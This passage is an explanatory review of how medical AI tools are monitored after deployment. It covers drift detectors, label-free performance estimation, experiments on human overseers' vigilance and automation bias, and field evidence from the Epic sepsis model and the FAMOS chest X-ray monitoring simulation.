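An image has too many pixels to compare directly, so an input monitor first reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers, called features. Zamzmi and colleagues, mostly at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that simple statistics such as average brightness could not reliably separate chest X-rays from other kinds of medical image, so they used neural networks to produce the features instead. Their monitor calculates how far each day's images lie from the average of a reference set and plots the distance on a control chart. In a simulation, it detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays within a day. The method works only if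 the features reflect the changes that matter, and it does not measure whether the diagnostic model makes more mistakes on the new images.

A second approach compares the diagnostic model's internal representations of old and new images. The model, a neural network, converts each image layer by layer into a representation, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score for each disease. The approach assumes that a shift in the representations also changes the scores.

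An output monitor compares the scores themselves. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed that outputs can also reveal how common a disease has become. For a bleed detector, the calculation starts from

share of scans flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + false-flag rate × (1 − prevalence).

In the Medica audit, the software flagged 85.7% of scans with bleeding and 5.7% of those without, or 12.5% of all scans. If the share flagged rose to 17%, the formula would give a prevalence of bleeding of 14%, up from 8.5%. That estimate is valid only under label shift, when scans with bleeding and scans without it each look the same as before. If a new scanner raised the false-flag rate from 5.7% to 10.6%, the software would also flag 17% of scans, although bleeding was no more common.

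All three kinds of monitor can use the same statistical test, the maximum mean discrepancy. It transforms each list of numbers mathematically, averages the results separately for the old and new samples, and measures the distance between the two averages. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the analyst pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a distance at least as large.

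### The arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested automatic drift detectors on the arrival of COVID-19, a change that would have been obvious to radiologists. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. In March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage became frequent, while patients with other illnesses stayed away.

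The researchers ran a classifier for fourteen findings on these images and compared three detectors. One used image features from a separate neural network, another used the classifier's outputs, and the third combined the two. For the pandemic, they reported results for the combined detector, which compared rolling windows of 500 recent and 500 earlier images. It detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. They did not correct for repeated testing, so an isolated alarm could be due to chance.

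Kore and colleagues found that the classifier's AUC (area under the curve), averaged over all the findings, hardly changed. The AUC measures performance as the probability that the classifier scores a random image with a finding higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Performance could stay stable while the data changed, for several reasons. The classifier had no output for COVID-19, so the AUC did not reflect failures to recognise it. Averaging also hid some changes. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings moved more. Finally, the ground truth came from a program that extracted findings from radiologists' reports, and the program's accuracy might change when the patient population does.

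Sampling can create the same illusion. Suppose 8% of a tool's alerts for men and 20% of its alerts for women are false, and an audit always samples 90 alerts for men and 10 for women because that was once the hospital's mix. The audited rate of false alerts will be 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the true rate will rise to 18.8%, but the audited rate will still be 9.2%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that drift detection can show when a hospital's audit sample is out of date.

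Their other experiments created drift artificially, by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. The detectors' sensitivity varied widely between groups. The combined detector needed only 5% of the sample to be replaced before it detected extra patients aged 18 to 35, but 30% for patients over 65. This may be partly because young adults made up only 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the sample nearly doubled their share, whereas replacing 30% raised the share of over-65s only from 62% to 73%. But rarity cannot be the full explanation, because the detectors picked up extra inpatients, the most common class of patient, more easily than extra outpatients.

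Sample size mattered as much. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector gave a significant result once 40% of the new sample had been replaced with men. With 500 images in each, it gave no significant result even when 50% had been replaced. 500 images were enough to detect the pandemic, which was evidently a much larger change. A department that takes 30 images a day would need more than four months to collect 4,000.

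### A change with no effect on any output

Kore and colleagues showed that data can drift without a change in measured performance, but in a real event nobody can be sure which parts of the change affected the classifier. Badea and colleagues created a change and knew exactly how it affected the outputs.

One study used two public chest X-ray classifiers, each trained on a different American collection, and applied both to images from a third. It analysed five findings: collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, consolidation and oedema. Each classifier represents an image internally as 1,024 numbers, and its last layer computes 18 outputs as fixed weighted sums of those numbers.

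Because the representation has far more numbers than there are outputs, many changes to it cancel out and leave the outputs unchanged. For example, if a last layer calculates its score as 2a − b, adding 1 to a and 2 to b doesn't change the score. Badea and colleagues found directions in which the 1,024 numbers can change without affecting any output. They moved the representation of every image along one of these directions, by three different amounts in each classifier. All 18 outputs stayed the same to thirteen decimal places.

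Representation monitoring flagged all six of these harmless changes, and output monitoring flagged none. The changes were fairly large but not extreme, with measured distances between the 60th and 97th percentiles of those for the altered images described below. The researchers added this version of the control after their main analysis because the planned version protected only the five outputs under study.

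To keep the calculation manageable, the representation monitor tracked only the 64 directions along which the reference images varied most. When the researchers moved the representation in a direction outside those 64, the monitor raised no alarm in any of six attempts.

### Thirty altered images

The main experiment altered the X-rays themselves. There were ten kinds of alteration, each at three strengths:

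- brightness, contrast and gamma (the balance of light and dark tones)
- noise, blur and reduced resolution
- rotation
- a blank patch in the centre, and darkening towards the edges
- a mixture of brightness, blur and noise

For each of the 30 conditions and each classifier, the monitors compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. Representation monitoring raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations and output monitoring in 52%. On unaltered images, both gave false alarms in one or two of every 30 trials, so a high false-alarm rate does not explain the gap.

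The higher rate is not necessarily better. Representation monitoring flagged 90% of the mildest conditions, which included a rotation of three degrees. In 22 of the 60 combinations, the alteration improved the classifier's calibration, bringing its stated probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. A hospital that treated every alarm as a sign of worse performance would have been wrong about those cases, at least on calibration.

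Badea and colleagues then asked which signals could predict how much harm a condition did. They measured harm mainly with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). They fitted a formula linking each signal to the harm, using nine kinds of alteration and one classifier, and tested it on the tenth kind with the other classifier. Guessing the average harm gave a typical error of 0.0148. Predicting from the shift in the average predicted probability reduced this to 0.0068. Two other signals based on outputs also did better than the guess after correction for multiple comparisons, but neither representation signal did.

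The ranking changed with the definition of harm. The table divides each signal's error by the error from always guessing the average harm, so a figure below 1 means the signal did better than that guess. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value at a fixed decision threshold.

| Signal | Worse Brier score | Lower AUC | Lower F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
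| Shift in average raw score | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Distance between distributions of probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Distance between distributions of representations | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The shift in average probability was the best predictor in the first column and the worst in the other two. This fits how the measures are calculated. If an alteration raises the probability for every patient, the Brier score usually gets worse, but the AUC doesn't change because the patients stay in the same order. An alteration that mixes up the order of sick and healthy patients lowers the AUC but may leave the average probability unchanged. Signals based on the probabilities also have an advantage in predicting the Brier score, which is calculated from them. Only the Brier comparison was planned as a formal test, so the results in the other two columns are suggestive.

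A more serious reason for caution about the table is that both classifiers fell short of the minimum average AUC of 0.75 that the study had set, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol did not specify what to do in this case. The researchers kept both classifiers, disclosed the decision and gave up any claim about clinical use. The cancelling control relies on algebra and would work in a classifier of any quality, but better classifiers might well have produced a different ranking of signals.

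In an exploratory repeat with two other network designs, which reached 0.765 and 0.772, representation monitoring again raised six alarms on the harmless changes and output monitoring raised none. But when the researchers raised all of a model's raw scores by the same amount, output monitoring flagged all four of the larger increases, while representation monitoring flagged none of the six they tried. Representation monitoring is therefore not always the more sensitive method. In this repeat, the representation signals did predict Brier harm better than guessing, but less well than the best output signals.

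The researchers chose the 30 conditions, so the 97% figure does not estimate how often an alarm would sound in a hospital, where some of these changes may be rare and others weekly. Artificial alterations may also represent real ones poorly. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared the effects of simple image edits on chest X-ray classifiers with the effects of real changes of scanner and patient group. The effects of the best edit, a change in sharpness, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real effects. Images generated to imitate the new scanner or patient group reached 0.93.

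The experiments also measured harm only as a worse score. No doctor acted on the altered outputs, and a radiologist might have ignored the worst of them or ordered another X-ray. The correct answers stayed fixed in every condition, so the study did not cover concept drift, which can't be detected without ground truth.

Badea and colleagues recommend matching the response to the type of alarm. If only the representation has moved, the hospital should check its scanners, image processing and data sources. Before recalibrating the software or going back to an earlier version, it should have either supporting evidence from the outputs or delayed answers, or a rule agreed in advance.

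### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods go further and estimate the error rate itself, usually from the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model is right on about 90 of every 100 cases to which it assigns 90% confidence, so its average confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a simple drift detector on a model that compares a microscope image with two descriptions, "tumour" and "normal", and picks the closer match. They used images from three hospitals as the reference and images from two others, with different scanners, as the test. Input monitoring found a large shift at both test hospitals, but the AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other. On one of the four distance measures, images from the hospital where the AUC rose had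 shifted about twice as far as those from the hospital where it fell.

Predicted probabilities moved towards 50% at the hospital where performance fell and away from 50% at the other, so confidence distinguished the two. This happened in all 20 batches from each hospital, but batches from one hospital share its scanner and staining, so the result is closer to two observations than to forty.

Their model chose between two fixed answers. A language model that writes free text has no short list of answers whose probabilities can be averaged. This is one reason operators use a second model as a judge, as in Li's experiments in the previous section.

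Accuracy is often the wrong measure for a rare condition, so Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, estimate the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Their method treats positive and negative predictions separately. For the Medica figures, an estimate that 58.2% of the 165 flags were correct would give 96 true positives. An estimate that 98.6% of the 1,150 unflagged scans were correctly unflagged would leave 16 missed bleeds and a sensitivity of 86%.

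In this example, an error of one percentage point in the estimated share of unflagged scans that are free of bleeding leads to an error of eight points in sensitivity. If the true share were only 97.6%, the software would have missed about 28 bleeds and its sensitivity would be 78%.

Flühmann and colleagues tested several estimators on three public collections of chest X-rays. When a classifier was applied to images from the collection it was trained on, the accuracy estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average. On the other collections they were off by about five points, more than the four-point tolerance in the earlier CT example.

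Two simulations showed when the estimates fail. In one, the researchers added white bars to the X-rays so that the bars usually accompanied disease during training, and the classifier learned to rely on them. As more test images broke the pattern, true performance fell. The estimates fell too, but stayed too high. In the other simulation, the researchers varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, and every method's estimates were far off on some measures.

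These methods cannot guarantee an accurate estimate, because they depend on confidence keeping the same relation to correctness, which a shift may alter. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also finds, outside medicine, that such methods tend to overestimate performance after a shift. For a safety monitor, overestimating performance is more dangerous than underestimating it. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, propose recalibrating confidence separately for each class, but Flühmann and colleagues saw no conclusive benefit from a similar step in preliminary experiments.

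Another approach, importance weighting, reuses old cases that have confirmed answers and gives more weight to those that resemble today's inputs. Suppose a tool finds 88% of bleeds in younger patients and 79% in older ones. If older patients' share of the bleeds rises from 50% to 80%, the estimated sensitivity falls from 83.5% to 80.8%. The estimate is right only if the tool still performs as before within each age group. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimators commonly assume that the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) is also limited, as its title indicates, to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but this relation does not.

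One precaution is to identify the type of shift before trusting an estimate. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) combines image features with the classifier's outputs to distinguish changes in prevalence, changes in the images and mixtures of the two. The method does not need confirmed answers, but it does not identify concept drift.

### Alarms with a conditional guarantee

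Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) provide a limit on false alarms in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each case. These predictions are usually poor, so the researchers use them only to sort cases into likely high and low errors. Using data with known answers, they choose the dividing line that catches as many high-error cases as possible while ensuring that at most 20% of the cases above it are wrongly marked. In use, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the line and applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's confidence sequences to that share.

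The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below the chosen level, provided that low-error cases that the second model wrongly marks as high-error do not become more common than they were in the original data. If a hospital starts to receive many patients whose scans look unusual but are easy to read, the second model may mark them as likely errors, which can set off a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in their experiments, but a deployer without the correct answers cannot check whether it holds. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the monitor can miss concept drift entirely because the second model works from the inputs alone.

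The method detected 83% of the harmful artificial shifts on four datasets, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on 2014 US census data from one state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false, while the simpler version detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

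Badea and colleagues tested a version of this method in their X-ray study, where it predicted Brier harm no better than guessing. They do not treat the result as evidence against the original method, because their second model explained less than a tenth of the variation in errors and they left out the sequential part.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of drift alarms, their tendency to go off for harmless changes. Its main monitor ranks the model's error on each new case among its earlier errors. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the monitor uses the betting method described earlier to test whether the ranks fit that pattern. When the inputs change, the monitor gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, so the comparison stays fair. A second monitor tracks only the inputs.

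Together, the two monitors help identify the cause. If only the input monitor reacts, the patients have changed but the system can adjust. If both react, the new patients are too different from the old ones for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor reacts, the likely cause is concept drift.

The main monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as long as the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged and the reweighting is accurate. If the reweighting is inaccurate, a harmless change in the patients can trigger an alarm. Prinster and colleagues have since added a condition missing from their original theorem, but the condition holds automatically in the setting they tested.

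Unlike its companion and the method of Amoukou and colleagues, the main monitor needs the true answer for every case, but it can detect concept drift quickly. On data about medical spending, it detected a harmful change after an average of 116 cases, against 537 for a comparable test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. When the methods had to control only the average time between false alarms, the gap narrowed to 102 cases against 111. These delays assume that each true answer arrives immediately, so if diagnoses take three months to confirm, the alarm will come three months later.

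## Experiments with human overseers

An alarm from a control chart or drift detector protects people only if someone reads it, decides that something is wrong and acts. Most experiments on overseers test whether people notice faults in individual AI outputs, and very few show them the aggregate figures that a safety team would see.

### Monitoring as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect physical signals such as tones. The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty behaviour from sound behaviour, from response bias, the readiness to report a fault. An overseer may therefore report more faults than a colleague without being better at recognising them.

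Suppose a safety officer reads weekly performance reports on AI systems. Each report gives some evidence of a fault. Faulty systems produce more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures sensitivity. The officer raises an alarm when the evidence passes a chosen point, called the criterion.

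The table assumes 1,000 reports, ten real faults and a d′ of 2. It gives the criterion in standard deviations above the average for sound systems.

| Criterion | Faults caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 157 | 5% |
| 1.8 | 5.8 | 36 | 14% |
| 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 67% |

With a criterion of 1.0, halfway between the two averages, the officer catches most faults, but 19 alarms in 20 are false. A criterion of 3.3 gives the fewest total mistakes, but it misses nine faults in ten and is barely better than ignoring the reports. If a missed fault is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 1.8, which still misses four faults in ten.

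The officer reads the reports equally carefully in every row. The results are poor because faults are rare. If half the reports showed a fault, 84% of the alarms at a criterion of 1.0 would be real.

*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity and response bias in people looking for gender discrimination. Participants learned a company's rule for awarding pay rises, then flagged human supervisors' decisions that looked biased. They were more inclined to suspect discrimination when a decision denied someone a rise than when it granted one. The difference was mostly in response bias, with only a small effect on sensitivity. If people who oversee AI systems behave the same way, they will be less inclined to report a system that wrongly favours some applicants than one that wrongly rejects others.

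### Having, noticing and understanding the evidence

According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can monitor successfully only if the relevant information is available to them, they detect it, and they interpret it correctly.

Information is available if it reaches overseers in time and in a form they can use. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They saw only one case at a time. They had read that the system was 96% accurate in validation, but in the experiment its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

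The physicians' accuracy fell too, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to judge each recording before they saw the advice, and the accuracy of those first judgements did not decline. From the second block onwards, physicians therefore did worse with the AI system than they would have alone. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

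Physicians could have detected the decline by counting how often they disagreed with the system, though they would have had to keep the count in their heads. A physician who was right on 75% of recordings, and whose errors were unrelated to the system's, would have disagreed with it on about 30% of recordings in the first block and 75% in the last.

People can miss a malfunction even when the evidence is on the screen. In the last block, the researchers paired each heart sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Most physicians reported no malfunction. Because the mismatch came in the same block as the fall to 0%, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The decline also took place over only 40 cases. In a hospital, it might take months and would probably be harder to notice.

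The third precondition, correct interpretation, is easiest to study when the evidence is plain. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had.

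When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average. Labelling the grade as AI-generated increased this error by 0.30 points (22%) after adjustment for differences between teachers, and by 0.20 points without adjustment. When the grade was too generous, the error was larger under both labels, at 1.8 to 1.9 points, and the label made no detectable difference.

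Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference to the AI system's perceived ability. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the system's ability below a human colleague's, even when the grade was harsh. Each teacher also judged only one exercise, so the experiment cannot show whether teachers would have recognised a consistently harsh system.

An unfair output is harder to recognise on its own than a wrong grade. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory system's advice as often as a fair one's. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, but the professionals' own prejudices still influenced their choices.

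Langer and colleagues point out that even overseers who have figures for each group need a standard of fairness. Suppose a system shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is a fault if the standard requires at least 80%. An overseer who compares only equally qualified applicants may find no fault. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether the provider's choice of standard would bind a deployer's overseer.

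### Experiments with aggregate figures

One of the closest tests of how people read aggregate figures is a 1994 experiment, *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*. Participants saw the qualifications and salaries of men and women in ten departments of an imaginary company. They easily detected discrimination when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department, but found it harder to detect when the better-qualified sex earned more, but not by enough. For example, people can see at once that something is wrong if women with ten years' experience earn less than men with eight. If the women earn 2% more than men with only five years' experience, people have to work out how much more the women should earn.

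How the experimenters organised the figures also affected how easily participants saw the unfairness. The layout of a dashboard for an AI system could have a similar effect. A table of error rates by hospital site may make a bad site easy to spot, but it cannot show that a site with unusually easy cases should have done much better.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a dashboard that recommended job applicants and sometimes made mistakes. Participants who saw highly aggregated data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that displayed it than those who saw more detail, and the paper recommends showing less aggregated data. This is weak evidence about displays for aggregate monitoring, because the dashboard summarised the applicants, whereas a safety team needs a summary of the AI system's own record.

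Some researchers deliberately avoid testing whether people can see a pattern in an algorithm's decisions. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) told participants which group an algorithm favoured, so that the results would not depend on their ability to estimate its effects. That was sensible for a study of attitudes, but it does not show how many people would have noticed the discrimination without being told.

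### Overseeing an AI grader

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people acted as overseers for the first time. Each workshop had three participants, who were computer scientists or psychologists with grading experience. They received printed student answers to two exercises, 41 answers to each, with the points OpenAI's o4-mini model had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check whether the system graded correctly.

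Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the system's. They had less than 15 seconds per answer, so they could not finish, and they found the work inefficient and frustrating. One participant knew that the task was oversight but "reverted to old habits of grading exams". Another said it was hard to concentrate on overseeing the system with so little information about it. The printed sheets listed individual answers without any summary, which probably encouraged participants to grade each one.

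After reflecting on the task, participants proposed checking only answers with zero or full marks, answers from students on the edge of failing, or whichever answers were easiest or most fun to check. Checking borderline students may prevent unjust fails, and checking extreme grades may uncover a weakness in the system. None of these selections gives a fair estimate of the system's overall error rate, which requires a random sample. Regrading 20 random answers would have taken 20 minutes. If all 20 grades had been correct, the system's error rate could still have been as high as about 15%, by the rule of three.

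The participants then designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade so that users would not feel obliged to check them all. The designs also included filters, confidence scores and reminders to take breaks. Based on the workshops and research on job design, Faas and colleagues also suggest showing the distribution of points and the system's average confidence for each type of exercise. They did not test whether any of these features helps overseers find more errors, and twelve participants are too few to show how common the urge to regrade is.

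### Falling vigilance and repeated false alarms

Overseers also have to keep paying attention when nothing seems to happen. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make self-control one of four conditions for effective oversight. They argue that a person cannot meet it if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, such as watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles.

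The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured the loss of attention in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reporting any double steps, which were rare. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter after that.

People can miss more of an automatic system's failures when its reliability is constant. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability alternated between high and low, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. The difference disappeared when monitoring the gauges was their only task. A safety officer who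 has other duties and oversees a system that has run steadily for a year is closer to the constant-reliability condition.

False alarms also reduce attention because people learn to ignore them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), using alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as were real. At the lowest criterion in the earlier table, only 5% of the alarms are real. If a team responded to 5% of them without being able to tell which were real, it would on average deal with fewer than one of the eight faults the officer had caught.

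This is a reason to accept slower charts with fewer false alarms. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) also supports this choice, citing earlier research in which practitioners wanted meaningful alerts that did not overload them.

### Training, sampling rules and better displays

These results do not show that people are bound to be poor overseers. In the studies of automation that Kupfer and colleagues review, people who saw a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. In a flight simulator, participants who learned about automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it, did better than those who were only prompted to check. Adding a second crew member did not help.

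Warnings had a more limited effect in Kupfer and colleagues' own hiring experiment. Participants warned that the system could make errors checked its advice more and thought their decisions were better. Those who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but the warning did not measurably improve the choices. Reminding participants that they were responsible for the decision did not increase checking. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found a clearer benefit, since people who were warned took on less of an AI system's bias.

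In the heart-sound experiment, requiring physicians to judge the recording before seeing the system's advice brought no overall improvement. In the last block, these physicians were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves more than they doubted the system, and conclude that hospitals and providers may be better placed to find such faults because they can track results across many patients.

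More time may help overseers reduce unfairness. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters' lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform were fairer by gender than lists from AI alone, especially when the recruiters deliberated more. It did not test whether recruiters could recognise bias in the AI system. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made parole decisions fairer.

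The case for sampling rules is based more on arithmetic than on experiments. Suppose an automatic filter passes on only the more suspicious reports, so that one in ten shows a real fault instead of one in a hundred. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 1.8, 64% of the safety officer's alarms would be real, up from 14%. The team would still need to sample the reports the filter rejected.

A better display could raise sensitivity. If it increased d′ from 2 to 3, an officer with a criterion of 1.8 would catch about nine faults in ten instead of six, with no more false alarms. It is not yet known whether any display achieves such a gain for aggregate monitoring. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) proposes compact charts of how a model's predictions and performance change over time, and lists their design among the unsolved research problems.

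## Prediction models observed in hospitals

Much of the published field evidence on prediction models comes from hospitals, because they use many models and record what happens to each patient. But staff act on the predictions, and their actions change the outcomes that analysts use to score the models.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

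The best-known test of the model is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model's AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported and not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, but the model flagged 18% of patients. Even if it had caught every case, 11 of every 18 flags would have been false.

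Epic responded that doctors and nurses should use a higher alert threshold to reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would address the complaint about false positives but not the one about the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The two sides also used different ground truth, as Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called that definition imprecise but accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong.

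*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of the Epic sepsis model at other hospitals gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. They lined up the hospitals by the week of their first case and counted at most one alert per patient per day:

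| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

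The fall in patient numbers explains part of the rise in the share. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept away fairly healthy people who would seldom have set off an alert. If none of the missing patients would have set one off, the share would have risen to 14% without any extra alerts. The rest of the rise came from about 410 additional alerts a day. A team that tracked only the number of alerts would have missed the change in the first week, when the number dipped slightly but the share had already begun to climb.

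Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. The extra alerts may have been correct, because many of the remaining patients were very ill. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

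Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with the old version running silently for comparison. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

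The 60% figure also leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught there to about 42%.

According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

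### FAMOS: a simulation on past X-rays

Automatic output monitoring might have detected the change in sepsis alerts before the nurses complained. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in September 2026, tested whether such monitoring is feasible across hospitals. The system processes data inside each hospital and shares only summary figures. The researchers installed it at two NHS Trusts and ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. This was a simulation, and the results did not affect patient care. Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

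For each finding a tool could report, a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart compared the tool's outputs with the rate expected for patients of the same age and sex. The charts were designed to detect large changes, namely a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. For a finding reported on 10% of images, that means a rise to about 18% or a fall to about 5%.

Most findings stayed stable. One tool began to report one kind of lung opacity more often and two findings about the aorta less often, and the other began to report masses in the middle of the chest more often. These four signals are hard to interpret because each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. Two tools with twenty findings each would need 80 charts, which would produce four false alarms on average even if nothing had changed. The researchers also had no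 ground truth to show whether either tool had become less accurate.

These results come from only one site, because the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days and the researchers tried to extract the second site's data after that period had ended. At the first site, the input monitor marked 78 images as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. The researchers had set the limit so that a little under a tenth of the images would exceed it, so the number of marked images means little.

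FAMOS also tracked how often human readers agreed with the tools, since rising agreement can be a sign that people have stopped checking. Four readers at each site judged 18 X-rays at each of ten time points over three months. They could accept a tool's output only if they agreed with all of its findings.

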